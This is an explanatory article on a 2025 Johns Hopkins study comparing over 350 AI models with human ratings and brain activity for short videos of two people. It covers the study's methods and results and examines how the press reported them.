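# Modeling Dynamic Social Vision: The 2025 Johns Hopkins Study Comparing AI Models with Human Perception of Social Interactions

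## What did the study test, and how?

Garcia, McMahon and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Dynamic Social Vision Highlights Gaps Between Deep Learning and Humans*, tested whether AI models represent short scenes of people in a way that matches human perception. They ran more than 350 models on three-second clips of two people doing everyday things, or on written captions of those clips. They then checked how well each model's embedding (the list of numbers it uses to represent an image, video or sentence) predicted viewers' judgments of the scene and viewers' brain activity as they watched, and found that no model matched both.

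All five authors worked at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore. Kathy Garcia and Emalie McMahon contributed equally and are co-first authors, Colin Conwell and Michael Bonner are co-authors, and Leyla Isik is the senior author. Isik leads the lab where Garcia was a doctoral student. Press coverage such as Neuroscience News' *AI Still Falls Short in Understanding Human Social Interactions* calls Isik the lead author, although Garcia and McMahon are listed first. The team presented the work in April 2025 at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference.

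### Why moving scenes?

Deep neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting many numerical weights, have been the best available models of human vision for about a decade. They are best in the narrow sense that a network's embedding of a photograph predicts a person's brain responses to the same photograph better than rival accounts do. Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2024) compared 224 models with brain data this way in *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation*, and the Johns Hopkins team adopted the approach and the software. But most of this research used still pictures of objects and scenes, and the brain may process moving people in different regions.

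In the classic account, which Leslie Ungerleider and Mortimer Mishkin described in 1982, two pathways lead out of early visual cortex. The ventral stream, along the underside of the brain, recognises objects, faces and places. The dorsal stream, over the top, deals with where things are and how to reach for them. Pitcher and Ungerleider (2021), in *Evidence for a Third Visual Pathway Specialized for Social Perception*, proposed a third pathway on the side of the brain. It runs through a motion-sensitive area into the superior temporal sulcus (STS), a groove in the temporal lobe. Garcia and colleagues call it the lateral stream.

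Pitcher and Ungerleider's case for a separate lateral stream draws partly on tracer studies in macaques, which show a route from primary visual cortex to the motion area and on into the superior temporal sulcus (STS) that bypasses the ventral stream. In humans, a face-selective area in the STS responds more to moving faces than to still ones, while the ventral face areas show little or no such preference. Stronger, causal evidence comes from experiments that disrupted these areas with magnetic pulses. Disrupting a ventral face area reduced the STS's response to still faces but not to moving ones, and disrupting the STS itself reduced its response to moving faces but not to still ones. If Pitcher and Ungerleider are right, a network's success at predicting responses to photographs is evidence that it fits the ventral stream, but its fit to the lateral stream remains unknown.

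Weiner and Gomez (2021), in *Third Visual Pathway, Anatomy, and Cognition across Species*, accept the third pathway but argue that it does more than social perception. A brain-scanning study from July 2025, *The effects of spatial relations and motion information in social scene perception*, found that moving scenes produced more activity overall, but still scenes produced about as large an extra response to interacting over non-interacting bodies. The preference for interactions may therefore not depend on movement, so it was an open question how well a model given only still frames could do.

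### The clips and the eight ratings

The clips, ratings and brain scans come from an earlier study by McMahon, Bonner and Isik (2023), *Hierarchical organization of social action features along the lateral visual pathway*. They took the clips from Moments in Time, a large public collection of short videos. They kept only clips with exactly two people, because the number of people in a scene tends to correlate with how social it is. They excluded staged scenes, animation, obvious cuts, slow motion and shots of someone talking to a person off camera. The clips have no sound.

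McMahon and colleagues also tried to reduce the correlation between features. People who act together usually stand close together, so a model could seem to detect joint action when it had only detected distance. The researchers therefore removed a random share of the clips in which people were both close and acting jointly, which slightly weakened the rank correlation between ratings of distance and joint action, from −0.4 to −0.3. Finally, they removed some clips because of camera movement, which left 250, and set aside 50 of these for testing. They redrew the random split until key features had a similar spread in both sets.

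Online raters scored the clips from one to five on these features:

| Rating | What the raters judged |
|---|---|
| Spatial expanse | How large the space of the action is, from handling an object close up to kicking a ball at a goal |
| Interagent distance | How far apart the two people are |
| Agents facing | How far the two people face each other |
| Object directed | How far anyone in the clip is interacting with an object |
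| Acting jointly | Whether the people act together, as in dancing or fighting, or independently |
| Communicating | Whether the people are communicating |
| Valence | How pleasant or unpleasant the action is |
| Arousal | How calm or emotionally intense the action is |

Garcia and colleagues treat spatial expanse, distance and facing as visuospatial ratings, and the other five as ratings of action, social interaction and feeling. Each rater judged a few dozen clips on a single feature. McMahon and colleagues dropped raters who did not finish, used only one or two points of the scale, or gave answers very different from everyone else's. At least ten people rated each clip on each feature, and the models had to predict the average of their ratings.

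### The brain data

Four people watched the clips in an fMRI scanner, which tracks blood oxygen as an indirect measure of brain activity. Each came for four two-hour sessions and saw the 200 fitting clips nine or ten times and the 50 test clips 18 or 20 times. Four is a small sample for a psychology experiment, but the design makes up for this with repetition, since averaging many viewings of one clip removes much of the scanner's noise. McMahon and colleagues also did all the fitting and testing separately for each person before averaging across people. To check that the four were paying attention, the researchers mixed in videos of crowds and asked for a button press at each, and everyone caught more than 99 per cent of them.

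The unit of measurement is the voxel, a block of brain tissue about two millimetres across. Garcia and colleagues used only voxels that responded consistently when the same clip came round again, and they report results for eight regions:

- early visual cortex (EVC), the first stage of visual processing in the cortex
- the middle temporal area (MT), which responds to motion
- the extrastriate body area (EBA), which responds to bodies and to how bodies stand in relation to each other
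- the lateral occipital cortex (LOC), which responds to objects and has a part in processing actions directed at them
- the posterior STS (pSTS) and the anterior STS (aSTS), in both of which the voxels of interest respond more to two people interacting than to two people acting separately
- the fusiform face area (FFA), which responds to faces
- the parahippocampal place area (PPA), which responds to places

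FFA and PPA belong to the ventral stream. Garcia and colleagues count the other six regions as the lateral stream, which starts in early visual cortex (EVC) and reaches its highest level in the anterior STS. McMahon and colleagues used an anatomical atlas to define EVC and MT. To define the other regions, they ran separate scans on each participant, for instance with moving dots that traced two human figures, and selected the voxels that responded most.

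The brain comparison leaves out the temporoparietal junction, which many studies link to reasoning about other people's beliefs. McMahon and colleagues located this region, but its responses to the clips were too inconsistent to model. The brain comparison therefore covers seeing an interaction but very little of working out what the people in it think.

The 2023 project had already tied the ratings to these regions. Simple visual features best predicted activity in EVC and MT, and social features became more important in regions further forward. Along the STS, the communication rating predicted activity that no other feature could account for. In a commentary on the paper, Pitcher (2023) took this as support for a hierarchy within the third pathway. The ratings used in the later study were not arbitrary, because at least one of them tracks something that the STS responds to.

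### The captions and the models

A language model cannot process video, so Garcia and colleagues recruited 150 people online to describe the clips. Each participant wrote one-sentence captions for ten clips, covering the "actions and interactions" of the people shown. Everyone also captioned the same two extra clips, and the team excluded participants whose captions for those two differed greatly in meaning from everyone else's. Each clip had at least five captions in the end.

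The study tested 348 image models, which take single frames; 8 video models, which take moving clips; and about two dozen language models, which take the captions. (These counts add up to slightly more than the paper's total of 365, so "more than 350" is the safe figure.) The image models include networks trained to label photographs, detect objects or match pictures with text, and some trained on footage from cameras worn by infants. The video models include SlowFast and TimeSformer, both from Facebook. The language models include GPT-2 and relatives of BERT, two older and fairly small systems, as well as commercial embeddings from OpenAI and Cohere. They do not include the newest commercial models that can watch a video and discuss it.

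The study used publicly available models, which differ in many ways at once. If video models beat image models in some brain region, the cause could be the movement in their input or their different training data. The set also includes 348 image models but only 8 video models, so image models have far more chances to produce the best score. The comparison of class averages therefore deserves at least as much attention as the list of top-scoring models.

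### From clip to score

One of the image models was the image half of CLIP, an OpenAI network trained to match pictures with captions. Garcia and colleagues gave it seven frames evenly spaced across each three-second clip, recorded the activations at every layer, and averaged them over the frames. The average doesn't depend on the order of the frames, so the same frames in reverse would give the same embedding. In early trials, a single frame worked almost as well as seven, so the image models seem to have gained little from the extra frames.

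One layer of such a network can produce hundreds of thousands of numbers. To make the next step manageable, the team compressed each layer by random projection, which replaces the original numbers with a smaller set of random weighted sums of them. A result called the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma gives the size that is enough to keep squared distances between $n$ points within a tolerance $\varepsilon$, with high probability:

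$$k \ge \frac{4 \ln n}{\varepsilon^2/2 - \varepsilon^3/3}$$

For 250 clips and a tolerance of 10 per cent, the compressed layer has about 4,732 numbers per clip, which matches the figure in the paper. Clips that were alike in the original layer are still alike after compression.

Then comes the linear mapping, a weighted sum of the embedding fitted to predict a human rating. Garcia and colleagues used ridge regression, which picks the weights $w$ that minimise

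$$\sum_{i=1}^{200} (y_i - w \cdot x_i)^2 + \alpha \lVert w \rVert^2$$

where $x_i$ is the compressed embedding of clip $i$, $y_i$ is its average rating, and both are on a standardised scale. The first term is the prediction error on the 200 fitting clips. The second is a penalty on large weights. Without it, 4,732 adjustable weights could reproduce 200 ratings perfectly in infinitely many ways, most of them useless on a new clip. The penalty accepts some error on the known clips in return for a rule that is more likely to carry over. Its strength $\alpha$ is itself a choice, and the team tried seven values, judging each by how well it predicted every clip from all the others.

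The team repeated this for every layer of CLIP, then used four-fold cross-validation to choose one layer to represent the model. They fit each layer on 150 of the 200 training clips, predicted the other 50, rotated until every clip had been predicted once, and kept the layer that predicted best. They chose separately for each rating and each voxel, so one layer might represent CLIP for valence and another for distance. They used the 50 test clips only after choosing the layer. The model's score is the Pearson correlation $r$ between predicted and actual values on those test clips, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. For brain data, a voxel's response replaces the rating. The procedure was the same for video models, with the moving clip as input, and for language models, with the averaged embeddings of a clip's captions.

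The study tested whether a weighted sum of the numbers a model produces could recover human raters' judgments of a clip, such as whether two people were talking. It did not ask the models these questions directly. A low score may mean that the information is absent, that it is present in a form no weighted sum can extract, or that 200 clips are too few to find the right weights. A high score shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. The language models worked from captions by people who had watched the clips and already put the social content into words, so a good score for a language model partly reflects the captioners' work.

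Human data are noisy, so even an ideal model would score below 1. Garcia and colleagues therefore compare each score with a noise ceiling, an estimate of the best score any model could be expected to reach. For the ratings, the ceiling is the agreement between raters. For the brain data, it is the split-half reliability, the correlation between two halves of a voxel's repeated measurements. Split-half reliability is a conservative ceiling, and a model that reaches it could still improve, because each half is noisier than the full average that the models have to predict and a perfect model has no noise of its own. By the standard formula, a perfect model could score about 0.82 where the split-half correlation is 0.5.

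With 50 test clips, any single score is also rather imprecise. A correlation of 0.5 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly 0.26 to 0.68. All the models were tested on the same clips, so they share some of that error, and it matters less when comparing classes of models. For those comparisons, Garcia and colleagues shuffled the predictions 5,000 times to see how large a difference between class averages chance alone would produce. The ranking of two individual models whose scores differ by a few hundredths is much less certain.

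## How well did the models predict human judgments and brain activity?

Language models predicted the human ratings best, and video models best predicted activity in the middle of the lateral stream. Garcia and colleagues list the 30 models with the highest average score across the eight ratings and the 30 with the highest average score across the brain. Only two models, both image models, appear on both lists, and both are poor at predicting STS activity and ratings of whether people are acting together.

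### Human ratings

Language models hold 28 of the top 30 places for the ratings, which is nearly every language model in the study. The other two places go to image models, and no video model makes the list. A language model also has the best score on each of the five ratings of action, social interaction and feeling. Image models lead only on the three visuospatial ratings. These are the scores for four models from the top 30:

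| Rating | CLIP ViT-L/14 (image) | DeiT3-large (image) | paraphrase-MiniLM-L6-v2 (language) | GPT-3 large embeddings (language) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial expanse | 0.771 | 0.820 | 0.764 | 0.769 |
| Interagent distance | 0.660 | 0.663 | 0.664 | 0.605 |
| Agents facing | 0.781 | 0.628 | 0.534 | 0.382 |
| Object directed | 0.535 | 0.504 | 0.576 | 0.707 |
| Acting jointly | 0.319 | 0.340 | 0.583 | 0.642 |
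| Communicating | 0.492 | 0.371 | 0.635 | 0.530 |
| Valence | 0.718 | 0.629 | 0.692 | 0.621 |
| Arousal | 0.392 | 0.300 | 0.684 | 0.633 |

CLIP ViT-L/14 predicts how much two people face each other better than any language model in the top 30, but it does poorly on whether they are acting together (0.319) and how intense the action is (arousal, 0.392). The small sentence model paraphrase-MiniLM-L6-v2, which has the best average of any model, scores much lower on facing (0.534) but much higher on joint action (0.583) and arousal (0.684). This is probably because people who caption a clip seldom mention which way anyone is facing, but they do write "dancing" or "arguing". CLIP predicts valence slightly better than the sentence model, so the image models' weakness doesn't extend to all emotional judgments.

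Garcia and colleagues draw the noise ceilings as lines on a chart without giving their values, so it is hard to say exactly how far these scores fall short of human agreement. A shorter version of the study, *Dynamic, social vision highlights gaps between deep learning and human behavior* (Garcia, McMahon and colleagues, 2024), reports that all the models came close to the level of agreement among human raters on spatial expanse. On the other seven ratings, models trained on images fell well below it.

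When models were averaged by class, language models had a smaller advantage than in the ranking, with a significant lead over at least one class of vision model on three of the eight ratings. They beat both image models (p < 0.01) and video models (p < 0.001) on joint action and arousal, but only image models on valence. The differences between language and vision models on communicating and object-directed action were not significant, and no class had a significant lead on any of the three visuospatial ratings.

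It is less clear whether video models predicted the ratings better than image models. Garcia and colleagues report in their results that video models did better on communicating, valence and arousal (p < 0.05), but write in their discussion that video models did not predict the ratings significantly better. Eight ratings and three pairs of model classes make 24 comparisons, so about one would pass the 0.05 threshold by chance even if no class were better than any other. The paper describes no correction for this, so the video advantage on ratings is best treated as unproven.

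### How precise is a score?

With only 50 test clips, the single numbers in the table have wide margins of error. Fisher's transformation gives their size by converting a correlation into a quantity whose sampling error is roughly normal:

$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{standard error} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

For CLIP's correlation of 0.319 on joint action, $z$ is 0.331 and the standard error is $1/\sqrt{47}$, or 0.146. The 95 per cent interval for $z$ is 0.045 to 0.616, which converts to correlations of about 0.04 to 0.55. The same calculation gives an interval of 0.36 to 0.74 for the sentence model's 0.583. Even allowing for the shared test clips, the significant difference between class averages is much better evidence than the difference between these two models.

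Qin and Isik (2025) re-scored the vision models in a later paper, *Simple 3D Pose Features Support Human and Machine Social Scene Understanding*, which tested whether body positions could explain the ratings. They dropped 23 fitting clips and three test clips in which their software could not track both people, and they chose layers by a slightly different cross-validation. CLIP ViT-L/14's score on facing barely changed, from 0.781 to 0.776, but its score on communicating rose from 0.492 to 0.631. Another image network, ConvNeXt-large, reached 0.672 on communicating, higher than any language model in the original top 30, the best of which scored 0.635. Qin and Isik did not re-score the language models, whose scores might also have risen. But if small changes to the clips and the fit can change a score by 0.14, the claim that the best model of communication is a language model is not very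 secure.

Image models have an advantage in comparisons of the best scores because there are so many of them. As a rough estimate, if every model's score came from the same bell curve, the best of 348 would on average lie about 2.9 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of eight only about 1.4. Image models outnumber language models by more than ten to one, which makes the language models' lead on the social and action ratings more impressive. The image models' lead on the visuospatial ratings is less impressive, since the class averages there do not differ significantly.

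### How much did the captions help?

A more basic problem with comparing language models to vision models is that a caption can describe the interaction that a vision model has to detect from pixels. A caption like "two people talking" already contains most of the answer to whether they are communicating.

Garcia and colleagues concede that their prompt, which asked for "actions and interactions", may have tilted the language embeddings towards social content. They reply that, with this help, the language models should have done even better than they did. Captions of high-communication clips often contain verbs like "talking", yet most language models still fell short of human agreement. This is a fair point about the language models, although some of the shortfall could come from describing three seconds of action in one sentence. It doesn't make the comparison with vision models any fairer.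 But the prompt's bias doesn't explain all the results, because a prompt about interactions ought to help most with the communication rating, and the language models had no significant advantage there.

Garcia and colleagues also consider whether language models do well because people rely on something non-visual when they rate social features. They think this is at most a partial explanation, because people make many of these judgments quickly and automatically, and because the ratings predict activity in visual regions of the brain that the language models cannot explain.

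To find out which parts of the captions mattered, the team altered them and measured how much the scores fell relative to the original scores. In one version, they shuffled the words. In the others, they masked all the nouns, all the verbs, everything except the nouns, or everything except the verbs, using software that labels parts of speech. Masking leaves a gap where each word was, so the sentence keeps its overall shape.

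Removing nouns lowered the scores for most ratings, but not for facing or communicating. Removing verbs also lowered the scores for most ratings, except object-directed action and distance. Some of these exceptions make sense, since "talking" suggests communication even without nouns, and "ball" suggests object use even without a verb. Shuffling the words significantly lowered the scores for only two ratings, spatial expanse and acting jointly. Garcia and colleagues conclude that the match with human ratings "does not rely on linguistic compositional structure", meaning how word order and grammar build a sentence's meaning.

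That conclusion fits poorly with the paper's later advice to model builders, which is to combine the relational structure of language with information about movement. If a jumbled caption works about as well as an intact one for six of the eight ratings, the language models are probably relying mostly on individual content words. But the experiment is not a strong test of relational structure, because none of the ratings measures who did what to whom. "The woman pushes the man" and "the man pushes the woman" differ only in word order and would get similar scores on all eight. A verb like "hugging" also conveys a relation wherever it comes in the sentence. Acting jointly, the only social rating that shuffling made harder to predict, is one where relations should matter.

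### Brain activity

The brain ranking looks completely different. It contains 24 image models, six of the eight video models and no language models. The table compares three of them with a set of hand-labelled features from the earlier study by McMahon and colleagues:

| Region | X3D-S (video) | BEiTv2-base (image) | CLIP ViT-L/14 (image) | Hand-labelled features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVC | 0.390 | 0.369 | 0.376 | 0.347 |
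| MT | 0.440 | 0.245 | 0.223 | 0.392 |
| EBA | 0.427 | 0.349 | 0.325 | 0.365 |
| LOC | 0.352 | 0.326 | 0.289 | 0.336 |
| Posterior STS | 0.251 | 0.275 | 0.245 | 0.261 |
| Anterior STS | 0.249 | 0.293 | 0.278 | 0.292 |
| FFA | 0.510 | 0.536 | 0.526 | 0.418 |
| PPA | 0.518 | 0.588 | 0.574 | 0.435 |

Video models predict activity in the middle of the lateral stream clearly better than image models do. In the motion area MT, every video model in the top 30 scores at least 0.376, and no image model exceeds 0.26. The gap is smaller in the body area EBA and smallest in the object area LOC, but the difference in class averages is significant in all three areas (p < 0.001).

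Training on human actions may account for some of the video models' advantage in MT, though movement in the input is the more obvious explanation. All the models trained on Kinetics, a large collection of clips of human actions, are video models. One of them, C2D, has little means of representing motion because it processes frames separately and combines them only by pooling. It still scores 0.376 in MT, far above the image models but below the other five video models in the ranking, which score from 0.408 to 0.440.

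In the posterior STS, video models significantly beat image models on average (p < 0.001), yet the best image model in the top 30 scores 0.287 and the best video model only 0.258. The image average includes hundreds of models, many of them weak, while the video average includes eight, so video models can beat the typical image model without beating the best ones. In the anterior STS and in early visual cortex (EVC), the class averages do not differ significantly, and the best model in each region is an image model.

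Language models did not predict brain activity significantly better than vision models in any region, and they did significantly worse in EVC, the face area FFA and the place area PPA. Earlier research with photographs had found that language models given descriptions of a scene predicted responses in high-level visual cortex quite well. Garcia and colleagues therefore doubt strong claims that visual cortex represents scenes in a language-like way. Their result also suggests that a model can be good at predicting what people say about a scene without resembling how their visual system processes it.

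### The gap in the STS

The top 30 models all score between 0.22 and 0.30 in the two STS regions, while most score between 0.5 and 0.6 in FFA and PPA. These raw scores do not prove that the models are worse at predicting the STS regions, because the noise ceiling differs between regions and even a perfect model would score low in a very noisy one.

Garcia and colleagues found in 2024 that image and video models were at or near the ceiling in FFA and PPA but well short of it in the STS. Noise in the data is unlikely to explain the STS shortfall. McMahon and colleagues noted that responses in the posterior STS were unusually reliable, and reported a mean squared split-half correlation above 0.1 in every region they studied, which corresponds to a split-half correlation of at least about 0.32. For a split-half correlation of $r$, a perfect model could score about $\sqrt{2r/(1+r)}$, which is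 0.70 when $r$ is 0.32. That is more than twice what any of the top 30 models achieved in the STS, and a higher reliability would make the shortfall larger.

The same formula makes the ventral results look somewhat less impressive. If the split-half correlation in PPA is about 0.6, a perfect model could score about 0.87. The best model in the ranking scores 0.593, about two-thirds of that. In the STS, the best models reach less than half of a perfect score, so there is still a difference between the two streams.

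The hand-labelled feature set is a useful comparison because it has only 32 numbers per clip: 20 from an early layer of AlexNet (an image network from 2012), three that summarise motion, and nine labels that people assigned, including the ratings of distance, facing and communication. These features predict activity in the STS about as well as the best networks, which use thousands of numbers, but they do clearly worse in FFA and PPA. What large networks learn about faces and places beyond these features helps them predict the ventral stream, but nothing they learn gives them a similar advantage in the STS. McMahon and colleagues report that even with the nine labels supplied by people, the full feature set fell short of the noise ceiling in every region.

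### Do model layers follow the brain's order?

Scores measure how much of the brain's response a model can predict, but not whether the model processes a scene in a similar order. In earlier work on object recognition, early layers of a network best matched regions near the start of the ventral stream, and later layers best matched regions further along. McMahon and colleagues had found a progression from simple visual features to social ones along the lateral stream, so a network that processes scenes in a similar order should show the same correspondence there.

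Garcia and colleagues found that early layers best predicted early visual cortex, but the best layers for the lateral regions, from MT to the anterior STS, were all at about the same depth. The expected progression from earlier to later layers did appear along the ventral stream when they mapped the whole brain.

An earlier analysis by the same five researchers, *Large-scale Deep Neural Network Benchmarking for Dynamic Social Vision*, did find a hierarchy in the lateral stream. They tested more than 300 networks on 200 clips and found that early layers matched EVC and MT best, middle layers matched EBA and LOC, and late layers matched the STS. They used representational similarity, which correlates how different each pair of clips is in the model with how different it is in the brain. Whether a hierarchy appears may therefore depend on the method of comparison. The low scores in lateral regions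 do not seem to depend on it, because the earlier analysis also found models near the noise ceiling in the ventral stream and significantly lower in every lateral region.

### Did the kind or size of model matter?

Very few of the usual engineering choices made a difference among the image models. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, did about as well as transformers, which learn which parts of the input to combine. Learning from labelled pictures worked about as well as learning without labels, and training on pictures paired with text brought no clear gain. Among networks from the Taskonomy project, each trained on one of 24 tasks such as estimating depth or recognising objects, no task stood out for predicting either ratings or brain responses. Networks trained on footage from infants' head cameras did relatively well but still fell short.

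Garcia and colleagues acknowledge that the models' other differences could hide a real effect of any one factor, which limits these null results. They reduced this problem when comparing labelled and unlabelled training by using only networks built on ResNet-50, a standard architecture.

Model size was only weakly related to how well models predicted human ratings. The correlation between a model's number of parameters and its score ranged from 0.11 for facing to 0.35 for acting jointly, so size accounted for at most about 12 per cent of the variation between models. For brain activity, the correlations ranged from −0.39 in EVC to 0.20 in LOC and were almost zero in the STS. These figures pool all three classes of model, so they may partly reflect differences between language and vision models rather than any effect of size.

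Nearly all the models in this comparison had fewer than about two billion parameters, so it cannot show how models far above that size would perform. A small sentence model predicted the ratings best, OpenAI's large embeddings came seventh, and Cohere's two models came 23rd and 24th. But the two commercial providers offer only a final embedding, while the team could search every layer of the open models for the one that predicted best.

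## What did Isik and the press say it meant, and does the study support it?

Isik told reporters that the results showed how far many AI systems were from being able to work among people, and she doubted that more data and bigger networks would be enough to fix this. The study supports her central claim that no tested model matched people on everything. It provides much less evidence about self-driving cars, robots or the future of AI, partly because it left out the most capable models of the time.

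The coverage began on 24 April 2025, the day of the conference presentation, with Basu's (2025) *AI Falls Short in Interpreting Social Interactions, Study Shows* in Bloomberg Law and *AI still can't beat humans at reading social cues* in Popular Science. A wire story by AFP Relaxnews followed. Inquirer, a Philippine outlet, ran it on 26 April, and The Star in Malaysia ran it on 28 April as *AI understands many things... except for human social interactions*. Also on 28 April, Marketplace, an American business news programme, published a longer interview with Isik, which is the source of most of her views on AI development.

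### What did the models have to do?

Garcia and colleagues took each model's embedding and fitted a linear mapping from it to the human ratings. They didn't ask the models questions or have them describe the clips. Popular Science, however, wrote that the researchers "posed similar types of questions" to the models, and Marketplace wrote that the models were largely unable to describe consistently what was happening. A reader of this coverage would probably imagine researchers showing a clip to a chatbot and asking it whether the two people were talking. Many of the image networks could not have answered such a question, because they can only pick a label from a fixed list. Earlier in its article, Popular Science described the method more accurately, writing that the models had to predict how people had rated the clips.

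The same article contrasts a human consensus with models that were "all over the place". People tended to give the same clip similar ratings. But the study measured only how well each of the 350 models predicted the average human rating, not whether the models agreed with each other. They could all have agreed and still predicted the human ratings poorly.

Basu wrote that humans "outdo" AI at understanding these scenes. But the study uses the average human rating as the correct answer, so people as a group cannot get it wrong. The closest thing to a human score is the agreement between raters, which serves as the noise ceiling. Basu's claim therefore means only that the models' predictions fell short of that agreement. This is still a meaningful result, since Garcia and colleagues describe the agreement as quite high.

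Press reports also contained smaller errors. Marketplace said the team gave the videos to over 350 open-source models, but the language models received only captions, and five of them were commercial products from OpenAI and Cohere. Popular Science wrote that every clip showed two people interacting, but some show two people who are merely near each other. Without those clips, the ratings of joint action and communication would have varied little.

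### How badly did the models do?

Isik told Marketplace that none of the models matched people's judgments or brain responses well on social attributes. When the interviewer took this to mean that AI failed "across the board", Isik corrected her, saying that some models were better than others but none matched all the human behaviours tested. The study supports this correction.

Her most striking example was that none of the models could do a "great job" of telling whether two people face each other. This is hard to reconcile with the result for the image model CLIP ViT-L/14, whose predictions had a correlation of 0.781 with the facing ratings. That means they account for about 61 per cent of the variation in the ratings across the test clips. With 50 clips, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation is roughly 0.64 to 0.87. CLIP even did slightly better on facing than on spatial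 expanse (0.771), which is supposed to be easy for vision models. The paper gives no figure for the noise ceiling, so it is unclear how much higher a model could score.

Isik's remark fits the typical model much better. The average vision model scored roughly 0.5 on facing, calculated from the comparisons that Qin and Isik later published. The language models also did poorly, probably because captions seldom mention facing. So "most of them were bad at this" would have been accurate, but whether "none of them was great" is accurate depends on what score counts as great.

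She also told Marketplace that AI seemed to lack abilities more basic than reading intentions, such as telling what a person is doing and who is close to whom. The study offers some support for the claim about closeness, because no model in the top 30 for the ratings scored above 0.68 on distance. It offers almost none for the claim about actions. Raters judged how far an action involved an object and whether the two people did it together, but not which action it was, so the ratings didn't directly test whether a model could tell cooking from dancing.

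AFP Relaxnews made a clearer mistake. According to the version in The Star, models specialising in video "proved particularly ineffective" at describing the scenes. In fact, the video models did better than the image models, with an uncertain advantage on three of the ratings and a clear one in the middle of the lateral stream. They trailed the language models on some ratings, which may be where the claim came from. But a reader would conclude that giving a model information about movement makes it worse at social scenes, and nothing in the results suggests that.

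The wire story also said the researchers attributed the models' shortcomings to their design, which draws mainly on brain regions that process static images, while other regions handle moving social scenes. The results are compatible with this explanation, since the models predicted the ventral stream better than the lateral stream. But the study did not test it, and two findings do not fit it well. Video models process movement but still fell short in the STS, and convolutional networks, whose design owes more to the visual system, performed about the same as transformers, which were first developed for language. In the paper, Garcia and colleagues suggest instead that the transformers failed because their training data and tasks never required them to represent people and objects as separate things with relations between them.

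### Self-driving cars and robots

Almost every report quickly extended the findings from three-second clips to machines on the street. Isik's example in Marketplace was the unprotected left turn, where a driver has to cross oncoming traffic without a green arrow and work out what everyone else is about to do. In a news release quoted by The Star, she said a self-driving car should know which way a pedestrian is about to walk, and whether two people are talking or about to cross the road. Basu cautiously added that the findings "could have repercussions" for robots in manufacturing and healthcare.

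The study did not test for these abilities, though it is reasonable to want them in a car. None of the models was a driving system or a robot controller. The clips came from a general video collection and always showed two people, whereas a driver at a junction may have to watch a dozen from a moving car. Isik's examples are also mostly about what people will do next, while the raters judged only what was happening in the clip they had just seen. A model might do well on all eight ratings and still be very bad at predicting whether someone will step off the kerb. A system could also learn to predict pedestrians' paths without representing whether they are friends having a chat.

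The communication rating does relate to half of her example, whether two people are in conversation. A company that used one of these networks, unmodified, for a robot's vision would have some reason to worry that a simple readout would miss part of that information. This warning is much narrower than the one in the press, and it might not apply if the company trained the network further on its own footage.

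Popular Science went furthest, setting the study beside reports of driverless cars going in circles and federal investigations of the robotaxi companies Waymo and Zoox. It also mentioned research suggesting that driverless vehicles may have fewer accidents than the average human driver. But nothing in the study connects any of the reported incidents to poor social perception, and a car can get stuck in a loop for many other reasons.

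When Marketplace asked about customer service, Isik said that most current applications there are text-based and that visual cues would matter for assistive robots. That is a sensible limit, because text-only chatbots don't use visual cues such as who is facing whom.

### How much can babies do?

Isik told Marketplace that it was striking how much of this "even little babies can do". She limited the claim to some base abilities, and there is good evidence that infants notice whether two people face each other. *Innate sensitivity to face-to-face biological motion* describes an experiment in which six-month-old infants saw two pairs of bodies at once, one face to face and the other back to back, and looked at the two pairs for different lengths of time. The ability may not require much of a brain, since *Neural selectivity for social interactions in the infant brain* describes an experiment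 in which newly hatched chicks spent more time near a screen with two hens moving towards each other than near one with two hens moving back to back.

Claims that infants evaluate social behaviour are less secure. Garcia and colleagues cite a 2007 study of how infants evaluate others to support their statement that human vision is tuned to social scenes within months of birth. The best-known finding in this research is that infants prefer characters who help to characters who hinder. Several attempts to replicate that preference have failed, as *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* reports. Its own experiment did find the preference in 11-month-olds, by measuring where they looked rather than what they reached for.

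Infants and models also faced very different tests. An infant passes by looking longer at one of two displays that differ in a single respect, while a model had to predict, on a continuous scale, how adults would rate cluttered real-world footage. CLIP's score on facing makes it likely that a simple readout of its embedding could distinguish face-to-face bodies from back-to-back ones, so the infant result doesn't show that babies are better than the best models at making this distinction. The result better supports Isik's other view that recognising an interaction can start from fairly simple visual cues, before any sophisticated reasoning about minds.

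### Would more data and bigger networks help?

Isik told Marketplace that AI "should be able to get there" and called the progress of the last decade amazing. But she thought some of these problems "might require a fundamentally different approach" from gathering more data and building bigger networks, and she wanted AI researchers to draw on cognitive science and neuroscience again, as they had before the latest boom.

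The study offers some support. Bigger models were only slightly better at predicting the ratings and no better at predicting the STS. More training data did not obviously help either. Garcia and colleagues found no clear differences between image models whose training data ranged from small subsets of ImageNet (a collection of labelled photographs) to a set that included about a billion Instagram pictures.

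But this is a weak test of scaling. Nearly all the models had fewer than about two billion parameters, and the correlations use the raw number of parameters. Gains from scale usually follow the logarithm of size, so going from 10 million to 100 million parameters helps about as much as going from 100 million to a billion. On a raw scale, the first step is a tenth as long as the second, so a straight-line correlation can understate a steady improvement. A proper test would be to train one design at several sizes on the same data and see whether the scores level off.

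"More data" is also ambiguous. Another hundred million captioned photographs may add very little about how people behave towards each other, while a large collection of social videos might add a lot. Garcia and colleagues acknowledge that large transformers might learn the relevant structure if they were trained on tasks closer to what people do. Changing the training of a familiar kind of network would be a smaller change than adopting a fundamentally different approach.

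The advice to return to cognitive science is a bet on future research, and the study did not test it. The paper points to some promising work, including transformers with brain-inspired circuits that track objects in a more human-like way, and programs that infer people's goals from their actions. But most of these goal-inferring programs cannot yet take raw video as input. Isik also has a stake in this approach, because her lab builds such models. In *Seeing Social Interactions*, a talk at Harvard that October, Isik (2025) presented one of them as a way to help close the gap. A month later, Qin and Isik made a milder claim about scaling, that human-like social understanding may need "not only scaling up" but also explicit information about body pose. This is easier to defend because it can be true even if scaling still works.

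### The missing models

Popular Science and Marketplace told their audiences that the study left out the newest models, and Popular Science added that some of the tested models were several years old. The wire story in The Star gave no such warning and concluded that machines in general still can't grasp the subtleties of social interaction. Isik's statement in the news release that "these systems can't right now" also suggests this conclusion.

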